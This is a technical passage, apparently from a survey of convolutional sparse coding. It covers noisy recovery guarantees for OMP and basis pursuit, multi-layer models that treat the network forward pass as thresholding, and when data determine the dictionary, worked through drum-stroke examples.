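These numbers come from first fitting the data by least squares on the true support. The residual has an inner product of at most 2ε_L with any atom, with the noise and the fit's response to it each contributing at most ε_L. Under the condition on k, the weights in Tropp's test from the noiseless case sum to at most ½, which leaves a margin of ½. Tropp's 2006 theorem then excludes every false atom if λ times this margin is at least 2ε_L, which gives the choice λ = 4ε_L. The penalty moves the coefficients by at most 1.5λ = 6ε_L from the least-squares fit, and the noise has already moved that fit by at most 1.5ε_L from the true coefficients.

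So the penalty accounts for 6 of the 7.5. If BP has found the whole support, refitting the coefficients by least squares lowers the error bound to 1.5ε_L. Papyan and colleagues also suspect that the 2ε_L in the first step could be ε_L, as in Tropp's version for the whole signal. That would allow λ = 2ε_L and reduce the factor of 7.5 to 4.5.

For μ = 0.09 the condition is k ≤ 4.04, so it allows four non-zeros per stripe, compared with six in the noiseless theorem. If ε_L = 0.04, then λ = 0.16 and BP finds every coefficient larger than 0.3. OMP finds the whole support if every coefficient is larger than 0.08/0.37 ≈ 0.22.

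The factor of one third in the limit is used for convenience, because it gives round constants. The proof also works up to ½(1 + 1/μ) if λ is 2ε_L divided by the actual margin. The next table gives the smallest coefficient guaranteed to be found, in multiples of ε_L, for μ = 0.09.

| Non-zeros per stripe | OMP | BP, with λ adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 6.8 |
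| 5 | 10.5 | 12.1 |
| 6 | 200 | 202 |

The adjustment matters more for the filter [1, 2, 1]/√6. Its bound is ⅓(1 + 3/2) ≈ 0.83 nonzeros per stripe, so the theorem as stated covers only the empty code. With λ = 6ε_L, the proof does cover codes with one copy per stripe, and BP finds every copy with a coefficient above 7ε_L. For OMP the threshold is 6ε_L.

The OMP theorem looks better throughout, but one faint stroke below the limit voids it for the entire recording, including the loud strokes. Its proof does show that OMP picks correctly until the largest remaining coefficient drops below the limit, after which OMP may add false atoms. BP may miss a faint stroke, but its guarantee still holds for the others.

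### The noisy experiment

Papyan and colleagues tested both theorems on the two-filter dictionary from their noiseless runs. They drew codes with 1 to 500 non-zeros, uniformly distributed between −a and a for several choices of a, and added white noise scaled to a norm of 0.1. Each patch covers 64 of the 640 samples, so the average patch contains a tenth of the noise energy, and ε_L is at least 0.032.

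OMP's distance from the true code stayed below the theoretical limit, even though the range where the theorem applies was marked without checking the condition on the smallest coefficient. BP's largest coefficient error stayed below 7.5ε_L for codes with up to four non-zeros per stripe, as the theory guarantees.

Support recovery succeeded well beyond what the theorems guarantee, up to a stripe sparsity of about 20 for BP and 40 for OMP. For OMP, the plot has two separate boundaries, one where the noise becomes too large relative to the smallest coefficient and one where the stripes contain too many nonzero coefficients.

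Besides the varying coefficient sizes, the set-up probably contributes to the factor of two between the algorithms. The experimenters told OMP how many non-zeros to look for but gave BP only λ = 4ε_L, which is chosen for the worst case and sets small coefficients to zero. Small coefficients were common, since the smallest of 100 values drawn uniformly up to a is typically about a/100. A trial counted as a success only if the algorithm found even the smallest one.

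### Stripe coherence with noise

The finer measures of overlap from the previous section carry over in the same way. There, a was the largest sum of overlaps between one support atom and the others, b the largest sum between an unused atom and the support, and recovery required a + b < 1. With noise, OMP finds the support if every coefficient exceeds

2ε_L / (1 − a − b).

For copies of [1, 2, 1]/√6 five positions apart, this is 6ε_L, as before. For copies three positions apart, which the plain theorem does not cover, it is 12ε_L. The copies can therefore be packed more closely, but each must be twice as strong.

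The same argument gives the condition max ζ < ½(1 + μ₀) − ε_L/|Γ_min| for the stripe coherence ζ, which counts non-zeros weighted by the overlap at each shift. Papyan and colleagues had used this measure only for noiseless signals. *Stability Analysis of ℓ₀,∞-Norm Based Convolutional Sparse Coding Using Stripe Coherence* (Fu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) extends the analysis to noisy ones. Its first theorem bounds the distance between the true code and the sparsest code that fits the signal to within ε. The other two concern OMP and differ in how they restrict the noise energy.

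Under an assumption they call reasonable, Fu and colleagues show that the first two theorems have conditions at least as good as those based on plain coherence, and tighter error bounds. The corresponding comparison in the noiseless case needed μ = μ₀, which fails if even one filter is smooth. *An improved theoretical analysis of convolutional sparse coding using stripe coherence* (Li and Chen, 2025) has since improved the condition for OMP and added a guarantee for BP.

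### When no sparse code fits

All these theorems assume a signal built from a true sparse code plus an error E, and they hold whatever the source of E. E can therefore include model error, the part of the signal that the dictionary cannot express sparsely even in a perfect recording. The algebra is the same for noise and model error, but model error behaves differently.

Suppose the drum's real sound is [1, 3, 1]/√11 and the dictionary has [1, 2, 1]/√6. On a circle of ten samples, no code, sparse or not, reproduces a single stroke exactly. On a circle of eleven, exactly one code does, and it uses all eleven atoms. The sensible description is one copy of the filter with a coefficient of 0.985 times the strength of the stroke, leaving a residual with norm 0.174 times that strength.

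The OMP theorem requires the coefficient to exceed 6ε_L, which is 1.04 times the strength, so it fails narrowly. With ordinary noise one could hit the drum harder or use a better microphone. Here a louder stroke makes the leftover louder by the same factor, and the condition fails at every volume. (OMP does pick the right position first in this case. The trouble starts if it continues and tries to fit the leftover.)

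If the signal did not come from the dictionary, the "true code" Γ is whichever sparse approximation we choose, and E is the error of that approximation. We can then use the theorems only to compare the algorithm's answer with Γ.

The difficulty that Simon and Elad found in photographs is therefore a trade-off between two terms of the theorem, μ and E. Including smooth filters raises μ, but without them the smooth part of the image ends up in E, where it is far larger than any camera noise. Removing the smooth part first, as the more successful applications did, avoids both problems.

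In their theory of layered dictionaries, Li, Feng and Zhou (2024) set separate tolerances for noise on the signal and for imperfect modelling, though they count non-zeros over the whole code. For compressed measurements, *Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems* (2022) describes approximate sparsity as the harder case. The number of measurements must grow in proportion to the signal's length if the error, in the Euclidean norm, is to stay in proportion to the non-sparse part of the signal for every signal. Recovering exactly sparse signals from noisy measurements does not require this many.

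Model error is also likely to be uneven, large at one unusual event and small elsewhere. A single tolerance for the whole signal lets an algorithm put all of its misfit in one place. In *Variations on the CSC model*, Rey-Otero, Sulam and Elad (2018) criticise the standard penalised problem for ignoring such local characteristics. They propose two convex alternatives that combine global norms with local penalties and constraints, and give algorithms that provably converge.

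We can also ask only how well the algorithm approximates the signal, without comparing its code to the true one. Known results for OMP show that after cK steps, its error is at most C times the error of the best approximation with K atoms, for some constants c and C. These results require a dictionary with a small restricted isometry constant. *Some theoretical and practical results on noisy signals recovery* (2026) points out that many practical dictionaries have large restricted isometry constants and a coherence close to 1, for instance when engineers estimate a wireless channel on a finely sampled grid. It proves a result for OMP with such dictionaries. As with the photographs, though, a good approximation does not show that the algorithm chose the right atoms.

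## Several layers, and the forward pass as a pursuit

A code can have structure of its own. If a drummer plays only double strokes, the code that lists the single strokes is itself a sum of shifted copies of one short pattern, and a second code can list where that pattern occurs. Papyan and colleagues built a model on this idea in their 2016 paper on convolutional neural networks, written with Yaniv Romano. Each code is a signal for the next dictionary:

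X = D₁Γ₁, Γ₁ = D₂Γ₂, Γ₂ = D₃Γ₃, and so on,

and every code has a limit on its stripe sparsity. The filters of D₂ extend over several positions of Γ₁ and over all m₁ of its maps, as the filters in the second layer of a convolutional network do.

In a small example on a circle of twenty samples, the first layer has the usual filter [1, 2, 1]/√6 and the second has the filter [1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1]/√2. If Γ₂ has a single non-zero, √2 at position 3, then Γ₁ has a 1 at positions 3 and 8, and the signal is two copies of the first filter. We can also write the signal directly in terms of Γ₂, as X = D₁D₂Γ₂. The product D₁D₂ is again a convolutional dictionary, with filter [1, 2, 1, 0, 0, 1, 2, 1]/√12. Papyan and colleagues call such combinations of atoms molecules.

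### ReLU as a threshold

A layer of a convolutional network takes the inner product of its input with every filter at every position, adds a number called the bias, and replaces negative results by zero. The last operation is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Soft thresholding, the shrinking step of iterative soft thresholding, moves each number towards zero by β. If we also discard everything negative, the result is

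max(z − β, 0) = ReLU(z − β).

So a network layer whose weights are the atoms of D and whose bias is −β performs one-step thresholding. Two layers compute

Γ̂₂ = ReLU(D₂ᵀ ReLU(D₁ᵀX − β₁) − β₂),

where Dᵀ is the transpose of D, which takes the inner product with every atom. Computing a network's output in this way is called the forward pass. In the multi-layer model it is a pursuit that estimates Γ₁ by thresholding, treats the estimate as a signal and thresholds again.

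The match has limits. A network's bias can differ from one entry to the next, and it can be positive, in which case the layer does not remove weak responses. Many networks also use pooling, which replaces each neighbourhood of entries with a single number, and Papyan and colleagues leave this out.

*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) dates the resemblance between sparse coding algorithms and networks to 2010, when Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun trained a network to imitate iterative soft thresholding. The forward pass is the first round of that algorithm, started from zero with step size 1. Papyan and colleagues later added a model of the signals, which lets one ask whether the forward pass finds the codes that generated them.

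ReLU produces no negative coefficients, but in principle this doesn't restrict which signals we can represent. For every filter d we can add its mirror image −d, so that a coefficient of −3 on d becomes 3 on −d. The enlarged dictionary has coherence 1, since d and −d have inner product −1, so the coherence theorems no longer apply. These pairs don't harm thresholding, because a copy of d in the signal gives −d a negative response, which ReLU removes. Papyan and colleagues avoid the issue by proving their theorem for a two-sided threshold, which also keeps large negative responses.

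### Uniqueness, one layer at a time

Write kᵢ for the stripe sparsity of Γᵢ and μᵢ for the coherence of Dᵢ. The uniqueness theorem of Papyan and colleagues is as follows:

If kᵢ < ½(1 + 1/μᵢ) in every layer, no other set of codes within these limits produces the same signal.

The proof applies the single-layer theorem repeatedly. Suppose two sets of codes produce X, both below the sparsity limits. Their first-layer codes are both sparse codes of X over D₁, so they are equal. Their second-layer codes are then both sparse codes of the same Γ₁ over D₂, so they are equal too. The same argument applies to each later layer.

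In the example, the 1s are at positions 3 and 8, so any stripe of five contains at most one non-zero, below the limit of 1.25. The second filter has inner product ½ with its copy five positions away, so μ₂ = ½ and the limit is 1.5. This allows one double stroke in each stripe of eleven, so both codes are unique.

The result also applies to fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. Such a layer is a convolutional layer with a single position, so its stripe is the entire code and the theorem reverts to counting all the non-zeros.

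### What the forward pass recovers

OMP removes the loud strokes before it looks for the faint ones. Thresholding subtracts nothing, so the loudest stroke interferes with the faintest. Let Γ_min and Γ_max be the smallest and largest non-zero coefficients in absolute value, and let ε₀ be the largest norm of the noise on any patch (ε_L in the previous section). With k non-zeros per stripe, the response of a true atom is at least

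Γ_min − (k − 1)μΓ_max − ε₀,

and that of an unused atom is at most kμΓ_max + ε₀. Some threshold separates the two groups if

k < ½(1 + Γ_min/(μΓ_max)) − ε₀/(μΓ_max).

Unlike the thresholding condition, the condition for OMP does not depend on the ratio of the smallest coefficient to the largest. For μ = 0.09 and no noise, the thresholding condition allows six non-zeros per stripe when all coefficients are equal, three when the smallest is half the largest, and one when it is a tenth. Below a ratio of 0.09 it allows none. Papyan and colleagues suggest that the ratio may matter less outside the worst case, but the failure below 0.09 is real. A loud stroke of size 1 gives some unused atom a response of 0.09, while a stroke of size 0.08 with nothing else near gives its own atom a response of only 0.08.

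The earlier signal with copies at positions 0 and 2 on the circle of ten breaks the condition in a different way. The response is strongest at the empty position 1, where it is 4/3, compared with 7/6 at the true positions, so no threshold returns positions 0 and 2 alone. With β = 1, ReLU returns 1/6, 1/3 and 1/6 at positions 0, 1 and 2. With β = 5/4, it returns only position 1. If the second copy has coefficient −1, the responses are 5/6 and −5/6 at the true positions, 0 between them and at most 2/3 in size elsewhere, so a two-sided threshold of 3/4 recovers the support exactly.

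A second layer can sometimes correct the mistake. Suppose its filter is [1, 0, 1]/√2, a pair of strokes two positions apart. With β = 1 in the first layer, the second layer has the same response, 1/(3√2), for a pair starting at position 9, 0 or 1, so it cannot tell where the pair starts. If we lower the first threshold to 2/3, the first layer returns ½, 2/3 and ½. The response for the true pair is then 1/√2, and the next largest is two-thirds of that. The first code still contains a false stroke, but the second code has its non-zero in the right place. The theorems do not cover this case because they require each layer to be right before the next one starts.

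### Why the values are wrong

When the condition holds, thresholding finds the right support but generally the wrong coefficients. It uses each atom's response as the coefficient, which includes interference of up to (k − 1)μΓ_max from neighbouring atoms, and soft thresholding also subtracts β. Without noise, a least-squares fit on the support would remove both errors, but ordinary networks have no such step.

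The next layer receives this imperfect code, and its error acts as noise. If the fullest patch of Γᵢ has pᵢ non-zeros, the error on any patch is at most

εᵢ = √pᵢ · (εᵢ₋₁ + (kᵢ − 1)μᵢΓ_max + βᵢ),

where Γ_max belongs to layer i. The forward-pass theorem of Papyan and colleagues requires the thresholding condition in every layer, with εᵢ₋₁ in place of ε₀ and a suitable threshold. It then guarantees the right support in every layer and an error of at most εᵢ.

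This theorem bounds the distance between the network's activations and the codes that generated the signal. That is a much stronger result than showing that a small change in the input changes the output only a little, which is trivially true of any network with bounded weights.

The error term can be large even without noise. In the example with strokes at positions 3 and 8, the first-layer threshold must lie between 2/3 and 1, and β₁ = 0.7 shrinks both coefficients from 1 to 0.3. The error then has norm 0.7√2 ≈ 0.99, while the condition for the second layer requires it to be below 0.35. The second layer still finds the double stroke. Its response is 0.42 at the right position and at most 0.21 elsewhere, so a threshold of 0.3 keeps only the right position, with coefficient 0.12 instead of 1.41. The theorem doesn't cover this case because its condition allows for the worst error of a given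 norm, whereas the first layer here shrinks both coefficients equally.

This roughly halves the number of non-zeros allowed per stripe in the first layer. Suppose all coefficients of Γ₁ have size c and the second layer's filter has q equal non-zeros, so that a lone coefficient of Γ₂ has size c√q. A valid threshold exceeds kμ₁c, so the error bound on a patch is more than √q(2k − 1)μ₁c. For the second layer, this bound must be less than half of c√q, so (2k − 1)μ₁ < ½. For μ₁ = 0.09, the limit drops from six non-zeros per stripe to three.

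Hard thresholding keeps large responses unchanged instead of subtracting β from them, and it recovers the example exactly. Papyan and colleagues guess that practitioners prefer ReLU because hard thresholding is discontinuous and makes training harder.

### Basis pursuit in every layer

As an alternative, Papyan and colleagues propose layered basis pursuit, which solves a full BP problem in each layer. Without noise, it recovers every code exactly if kᵢ < ½(1 + 1/μᵢ) in every layer. This follows from applying the single-layer BP theorem to each layer in turn. The condition does not depend on the ratio of the coefficients or on an accumulated error.

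Iterative soft thresholding can solve the pursuit in each layer. Unrolling the iterations turns each pursuit into a block of convolutional layers that share their weights, with connections that carry the input forward so that each iteration can compute the residual. Papyan and colleagues compare this network to recurrent networks and, more loosely, to residual networks, an image-recognition design in which connections skip over layers. With one iteration per block, the network reduces to the forward pass.

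With noise, the method uses the penalised form of BP, with a penalty of four times the patch error that enters the layer. If kᵢ < ⅓(1 + 1/μᵢ) in every layer, the method uses no false atoms, and the error on any patch of Γᵢ is at most

εᵢ = 7.5 · √pᵢ · εᵢ₋₁.

The 7.5 is the single-layer bound on the error of one coefficient. A patch contains at most pᵢ wrong coefficients, so the norm of its error is at most √pᵢ times this bound. With four non-zeros per patch, the error bound grows by a factor of 15 per layer and reaches 3,375 times the original noise after three layers. The third layer is guaranteed to find a coefficient only if it is larger than 7.5 · 225 ≈ 1,700 times the noise on a patch of the signal.

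With a least-squares refit after each layer, the 7.5 would drop to 1.5 wherever BP had found the entire support, and the factor after three layers would be 27. Some growth seems hard to avoid in a method that uses the data only in the first layer. Papyan and colleagues wonder whether assuming worst-case noise exaggerates the growth, and they leave random noise to later work.

### The experiment on synthetic signals

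To test the theorems, Papyan and colleagues needed signals that obey the model. Their first layer was the single Meyer wavelet with stride 6 mentioned earlier. All deeper layers used one filter of length 20 with stride 6, seven non-zero entries and a coherence of 0.00433. The entries were whole numbers before scaling, so overlapping copies either cancelled exactly or left a sizeable coefficient. This kept the smallest coefficients from becoming too small relative to the largest.

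For three layers, they drew a deepest code of length 100 with 20 to 66 non-zeros, each 1 or −1, and multiplied by the dictionaries. The other codes had lengths 600 and 3,600, and the signal had 21,600 samples. Without noise,

- layered thresholding, both hard and soft, found the right support in every layer of every signal, with errors below the theoretical bounds;
- the error was smallest in the first layer, and soft thresholding was less accurate than hard;
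- layered BP recovered all the codes exactly.

Papyan and colleagues then set the soft threshold to the smallest value that left the right number of non-zeros. This reduced the error and slowed the decline in accuracy from layer to layer, but hard thresholding was still better. The biases of a trained network are learned, so its errors may also grow more slowly than the theoretical thresholds suggest.

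With two layers and weak noise (the signal's norm was about 2,700 times that of the noise), all three methods again found every support. Layered BP with the theoretical penalty was no more accurate than soft thresholding and less accurate than hard thresholding. With penalties chosen by hand, it was about as accurate as hard thresholding in the first layer and much more accurate than both thresholding methods in the second.

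The methods' results differed clearly only with five layers and a signal of 777,600 samples. In that test, the coefficients of the first code varied widely in size, and both kinds of thresholding failed to find the supports, while layered BP found all of them. However, Papyan and colleagues made the noise about 1.7 million times smaller than the signal in norm, because the errors grow with depth.

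Each of these signals has at most one code, sparse or not, as in the earlier example with stride 2. This made the problem easier than it would be with an overcomplete dictionary, where the algorithms would have to choose among many codes. The stripes were also almost full, with eight non-zeros out of nine coefficients in the first layer. The experiment still confirms the theorems and the effect of the coefficient ratio.

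### Few signals satisfy every layer

Papyan and colleagues had to design their filters carefully because most dictionaries admit almost no signals. Over a dictionary of random numbers, even a code with only two non-zeros produces a Γ₁ with no zeros. Sulam, Papyan and colleagues conclude in *Multi-Layer Convolutional Sparse Modeling* that the model is empty for such dictionaries. They also point out that the layered pursuits do not return a signal in the model even when one exists, because their estimates satisfy Γ̂₁ = D₂Γ̂₂ only approximately.

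They address the first problem by making the deeper filters sparse. If each atom of D₂ has at most q non-zeros, each non-zero of Γ₂ creates at most q non-zeros in Γ₁. The stripe sparsity of Γ₁ is then at most c · q times that of Γ₂, where c is the number of patches needed to cover a stripe, about 2 for filters of equal length.

In the worst case, this growth rules out deep models. Even with c = 1 and two non-zeros per atom, a single non-zero in the tenth code can become 512 in a stripe of the first. The uniqueness theorem then requires μ₁ < 1/1,023, which two filters can satisfy only if they are more than 260,000 samples long. Filters whose non-zeros are far apart avoid this worst case. The double stroke has two non-zeros five positions apart, so Γ₁ still has only one non-zero per stripe.

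For the second problem, Sulam and colleagues replace the layered search with a projection, which looks for the signal in the model that is closest to the data. Their basic algorithm first estimates the deepest code by running OMP or BP once with the product of all the dictionaries, which is itself convolutional. It then multiplies that code by each dictionary in turn, starting with the deepest, to get the other codes, so every equation between layers holds exactly.

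The pair of copies at positions 0 and 2 shows the benefit. With the second filter [1, 0, 1]/√2, the molecule is [1, 2, 2, 2, 1]/√14 after rescaling. The signal is a single molecule, so its own atom has the largest inner product, and OMP finds it in one step. Multiplying back gives copies at positions 0 and 2, which neither single-layer OMP nor the forward pass found directly. OMP succeeds here because the second filter adds the knowledge that strokes come in such pairs.

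If the model holds, each code of the closest signal satisfies the single-layer stability bound, with the coherence of the product D₁⋯Dᵢ in place of μ. This bound does not accumulate over the layers, but the bounds for the practical algorithm grow slowly from the deepest layer towards the signal. The table gives them in multiples of the patch noise ε₀ for three layers with filters of equal length and four non-zeros per patch.

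| Code | Layered BP | BP on the deepest code, then multiplying back |
|---|---|---|
| Γ₁ | 15 | 45 |
| Γ₂ | 225 | 26 |
| Γ₃ | 3,375 | 15 |

The second column requires that no non-zeros cancel as the codes are multiplied back, and that the deepest code be sparse relative to the coherence of the full product. That coherence can rise or fall with depth. For the double stroke it is 2/3, the same as for the single filter, because shifting the molecule by one sample shifts both strokes by one. Sulam and colleagues found that it often fell with depth in dictionaries trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Small edges resemble their neighbours more than digit-like shapes do.

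Sulam and colleagues compared the two approaches on 500 of these digits. They projected the digits onto a trained three-layer model, added noise and tried to recover the codes. The projection method made almost no mistakes in the supports, while the layered method found only a small fraction of them. The layered method's first-layer codes were just as sparse and fitted the noisy image better, but they did not extend to the deeper layers. The test favours the projection method, because the same algorithm produced the codes treated as true. But the projection method was also more accurate in a separate test with randomly generated sparse codes.

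### Zeros as equations

Aberdam, Sulam and Elad (2018), in *Multi-Layer Sparse Coding*, object that the projection method searches for the deepest code without using the constraints that the middle layers place on it. Each zero in Γ₁ gives a linear equation that Γ₂ must satisfy, because the corresponding row of D₂ must have inner product zero with Γ₂. If Γ₂ has s non-zeros and the zeros of the middle codes impose r independent equations on them, only s − r degrees of freedom remain.

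This changes whether the model contains any signals. With a random dictionary, if Γ₂ has two non-zeros, a and b, drawn at random, then Γ₁ has no zeros, but we can choose the ratio a/b to make any one entry of Γ₁ zero. With s non-zeros, we can create s − 1 zeros in the same way. Aberdam and colleagues conclude that signals exist whenever s > r and that the middle codes need not be very sparse, much like the activations of real networks.

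With random dictionaries, the zeros in all the middle layers together must be fewer than the non-zeros of the deepest code. For example, a middle code with 1,000 entries, half of them zero, needs a deepest code with more than 500 non-zeros. So, as Sulam and colleagues say, no random dictionary gives codes that are very sparse in every layer.

The extra equations loosen the uniqueness bound. For dictionaries in general position, meaning without accidental linear dependencies, Aberdam and colleagues prove uniqueness when

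s ≤ ½(Spark − 1) + r,

where the Spark is that of the product of all the dictionaries. The classical condition is the same without r. With a Spark of 21 and r = 4, the limit rises from 10 non-zeros to 14. The theorem counts non-zeros over the whole code instead of per stripe, and it compares only codes that respect limits on both s and r. General position also excludes some useful dictionaries, including certain wavelet families.

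The error falls for the same reason. If we know the supports of all the codes and need only estimate their values under Gaussian noise, the projection method's expected squared error is proportional to s. Solving for the deepest code under the r equations makes it proportional to s − r, so with the numbers above it drops from 14 units to 10. But with sparse dictionaries r is often zero. In the double-stroke example, Γ₁ is zero at most positions because the only atom in use has no entry there, so those zeros do not constrain its coefficient.

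Of course, nobody tells us the supports in practice, and Li, Feng and Zhou give this as the reason why the idea fits few applications in *Convergence Analysis for Deep Sparse Coding via Convolutional Neural Networks*. Aberdam and colleagues do offer an algorithm, Holistic Pursuit, that estimates the zeros. It alternates two steps:

1. Solve a BP problem for the deepest code, under the equations from all the zeros found so far.
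2. Multiply back to the middle layers, take the entry closest to zero in a suitably chosen layer, and declare it a zero.

Each correct zero makes the next estimate of the deepest code more accurate, which makes the next zero easier to find. The algorithm adds only one zero at a time because a wrong one forces every later estimate to satisfy a false equation. It solves one BP problem for each zero in the middle layers, plus a final one, and the basic version requires the number of zeros in each layer as input.

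### Networks that converge to the codes

The forward pass gives each code one round of thresholding. Li, Feng and Zhou ask how well a network can do with more rounds and general dictionaries. They prove that if each code has fewer than ½(1 + 1/μᵢ) non-zeros in all, some convolutional network computes the codes with an error of at most

C · e^(−cR) + a constant times the noise,

where R is the number of rounds per code and C and c are positive constants. Without noise, halving the error takes a fixed number of extra layers.

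The proof uses a variant of iterative soft thresholding in which a second matrix W replaces D in the inner products with the residual. W is chosen so that each of its columns overlaps as little as possible with the other atoms. A sequence of small convolutions can reproduce any matrix, so a deep enough convolutional network can run every iteration, first for Γ₁, then for Γ₂ and so on.

Such a network is convolutional only in a weak sense, because its number of weights per round grows like the square of the total number of samples and atoms. For the fifty short filters on 10,000 samples from the first section, this is about 260 billion weights, while the filters themselves contain 550 numbers. The theorem also guarantees only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. Li and colleagues extend the result, with both caveats, to other activation functions and to transformers,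 the architecture of most language models, using the known result that attention layers can imitate convolutions.

They also report a bound on the effect of noise that is four times smaller than earlier ones in squared error. Part of the improvement comes from changing the problem. The earlier bounds, like the single-layer one, allow the true and recovered signals to be 2ε apart. In the new problem, the recovered codes reproduce the noisy data exactly, so the two signals can be at most ε apart.

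The experiments added a penalty on the absolute size of the activations while training image networks. Accuracy rose in most cases on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For a network that separates objects from their background, the share of correctly labelled pixels rose from 92.0 to 92.2 percent on one test set and from 91.7 to 92.1 percent on another. These gains are small compared with the standard deviation of about ten points. The results suggest that sparse activations do not reduce accuracy, but none of the tests compared the activations with a known true code.

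More recent work uses the layered model mainly to design networks. *A deep dictionary network-based foundation model for ultra-low-dose CT denoising* (2026) stacks several convolutional sparse coding layers to clean up X-ray scans taken with very little radiation, and turns the rounds of iterative soft thresholding into network layers. The network also computes its filters from each input image. The recovery theorems assume fixed dictionaries, so their coherence conditions would have to hold separately for every scan.

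## When the filters are unknown too

The theorems so far assume the filters are known. In practice, an algorithm usually has to learn them from the data along with the codes. A guarantee that the code is unique for one set of filters is then not enough, because a different set might explain the data just as well.

### What no data can settle

Four changes to the filters leave every signal exactly as it was, provided the codes change with them:

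- **Order:** exchange two filters and exchange their maps.
- **Scale:** double a filter and halve its coefficients.
- **Sign:** flip the sign of a filter and of its coefficients.
- **Shift:** move a filter one sample to the right inside its window and move its map one position to the left.

Scaling every filter to unit length removes the second ambiguity but not the others. Three filters still have 3! · 2³ = 48 equivalent versions, before counting shifts. Most uses of a code do not depend on which version an algorithm returns, but the shifts can mislead. Each filter has its own offset, so with one filter for the snare and one for the bass drum, finding which drum sounded first requires reading each map together with its filter.

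A theorem about learning can therefore guarantee recovery of the true filters only up to order, sign and shift. Sparsity has to rule out all other filters. Without it, a single spike would always be a valid filter, because every signal is its own code when the filter is a spike.

### Is the filter [1, 2, 1] or [1, 1]?

The filter [1, 2, 1] is [1, 1] convolved with itself, so any signal with code z over [1, 2, 1] also has the code [1, 1] ∗ z over [1, 1]. Each entry of this second code is the sum of two neighbouring entries of z. An isolated 1 in z becomes 1, 1, which has two non-zeros instead of one, but the run 1, −1, 1, −1 becomes 1, 0, 0, 0, −1, which has two instead of four.

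The next table compares three filters on these two signals. The absolute sums are for filters of unit length.

| Filter | Isolated copy: non-zeros | Isolated copy: absolute sum | Run of four: non-zeros | Run of four: absolute sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 1] | 1 | 2.45 | 4 | 9.80 |
| [1, 1] | 2 | 2.83 | 2 | 2.83 |
| spike | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Which filter gives the sparser description depends on how often each kind of signal occurs. If a share p of the events are isolated copies and the rest are runs of four, [1, 2, 1] needs 4 − 3p non-zeros per event on average, while [1, 1] always needs two. The longer filter is therefore sparser if more than two-thirds of the events are isolated. If we compare sums of absolute values instead, as BP does, the longer filter has the smaller sum only when more than about 95 percent are isolated.

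A random code over [1, 2, 1] is usually sparser than the equivalent code over [1, 1]. Suppose each position is non-zero with probability θ, independently of the others, and the non-zero values come from a continuous distribution. Adjacent non-zeros then cancel with probability zero, so the code over [1, 1] has density 2θ − θ², which exceeds θ for every θ between 0 and 1. If the values are instead 1 or −1 with equal probability, adjacent non-zeros cancel half the time. The density over [1, 1] is then 2θ − 1.5θ², and the code over [1, 2, 1] is sparser only when θ is below two-thirds.

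The exchange also works in the other direction, though it takes many more copies. On the circle of ten samples, the two filters can build exactly the same signals, but one copy of [1, 1] needs at least nine copies of [1, 2, 1], with strengths that alternate in sign and change in equal steps around the circle. If the true filter were [1, 1] and its copies were rare, choosing the sparsest code would easily rule out [1, 2, 1].

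### When the codes determine the dictionary

In the general problem, the dictionary need not be convolutional. Each signal is a combination of at most k of M unknown atoms, and we want to know whether a different dictionary of M atoms could also represent every signal using at most k atoms.

Identifying the atoms requires signals with more than one support. Signals that all combine the same two atoms determine the plane those atoms span, but any two independent vectors in that plane would explain the signals equally well. If other signals combine one of the atoms with a third, they determine a second plane, and the shared atom must lie on the line where the planes meet.

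Garfinkle and Hillar (2019), in *On the Uniqueness and Stability of Dictionaries for Sparse Representation of Noisy Signals*, turn this idea into a theorem with three conditions:

1. For any two supports that occur in the data, the atoms of both together are linearly independent.
2. Every atom belongs to the same number of supports, and the supports that contain it have no other atom in common.
3. Each support carries more than (k − 1) · C(M, k) codes, any k of which are linearly independent. Here C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k atoms out of M.

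Then any dictionary of M atoms that represents each signal with at most k non-zero coefficients is the true one, up to the order and scale of its atoms.

The large number in the third condition comes from a counting argument. A rival dictionary may use a different support for every signal, but only C(M, k) supports are possible. With more than (k − 1) · C(M, k) signals on one true support, at least k of them must share a rival support. These k signals are independent, so the k rival atoms span the same space as the k true ones. This holds for every support in the data, and intersecting the spaces that contain a given atom leaves only the line through that atom.

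The supports can be as simple as k neighbouring atoms in a circular order. Then M(k − 1) · C(M, k) + M signals are enough. For the filter [1, 2, 1] on ten samples and k = 2, this is 460 signals, with 46 on each pair of neighbouring positions. These signals determine all ten atoms even without using the fact that the atoms are shifts of one filter.

The third condition also rules out the confusion with [1, 1]. If every code on a neighbouring pair were a multiple of (1, −1), every signal would need two non-zeros with either filter, and we could not tell from the data which filter was used. Such data fail the condition because two multiples of the same code are linearly dependent.

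If noise means the rival has to match each signal only to within a small ε, its atoms differ from the true ones by at most a constant times ε. Garfinkle and Hillar extend the theorem to the dictionary that minimises the total number of non-zeros, given more signals. They also show that if the signals have at least 2k samples, enough data make the solution unique and stable for almost every choice of atoms and coefficients. In principle one can test a learned dictionary against the conditions, but no efficient method is known for the general case.

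Data can determine a dictionary even when some of the codes are not unique. Garfinkle and Hillar give an example with six atoms in five dimensions, where the first five are the coordinate axes and the sixth is the sum of axes 1, 3 and 5. If the data use only pairs of atoms that are neighbours in circular order, the theorem shows that the data determine all six atoms. But the sixth atom minus the first equals the third plus the fifth, so this signal has two codes with two non-zeros each.

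The theorem requires too many signals to be useful for convolutional dictionaries, because it treats every shift of a filter as a separate atom. Two filters on 640 samples give 1,280 atoms, and with 30 non-zeros per signal the formula requires more than 10⁶⁵ signals. Garfinkle and Hillar found in small simulations that a small fraction of the formula's number was nearly always enough, but a small fraction of 10⁶⁵ is still far too many signals to collect. Useful guarantees for filters have to exploit the fact that the atoms are shifted copies of the filters.

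### One filter and one long signal

Blind deconvolution is the problem of finding a filter and a code given only their convolution. Without sparsity, it almost always has several solutions. Convolving two sequences is equivalent to multiplying polynomials with those sequences as coefficients, where [1, 2, 1] represents 1 + 2t + t² = (1 + t)². One can usually divide the factors of the product between the filter and the code in more than one way. *Fundamental Limits of Blind Deconvolution Part I* (2014) proves that when the filter and the code both have even length, at least four, almost every pair is ambiguous.

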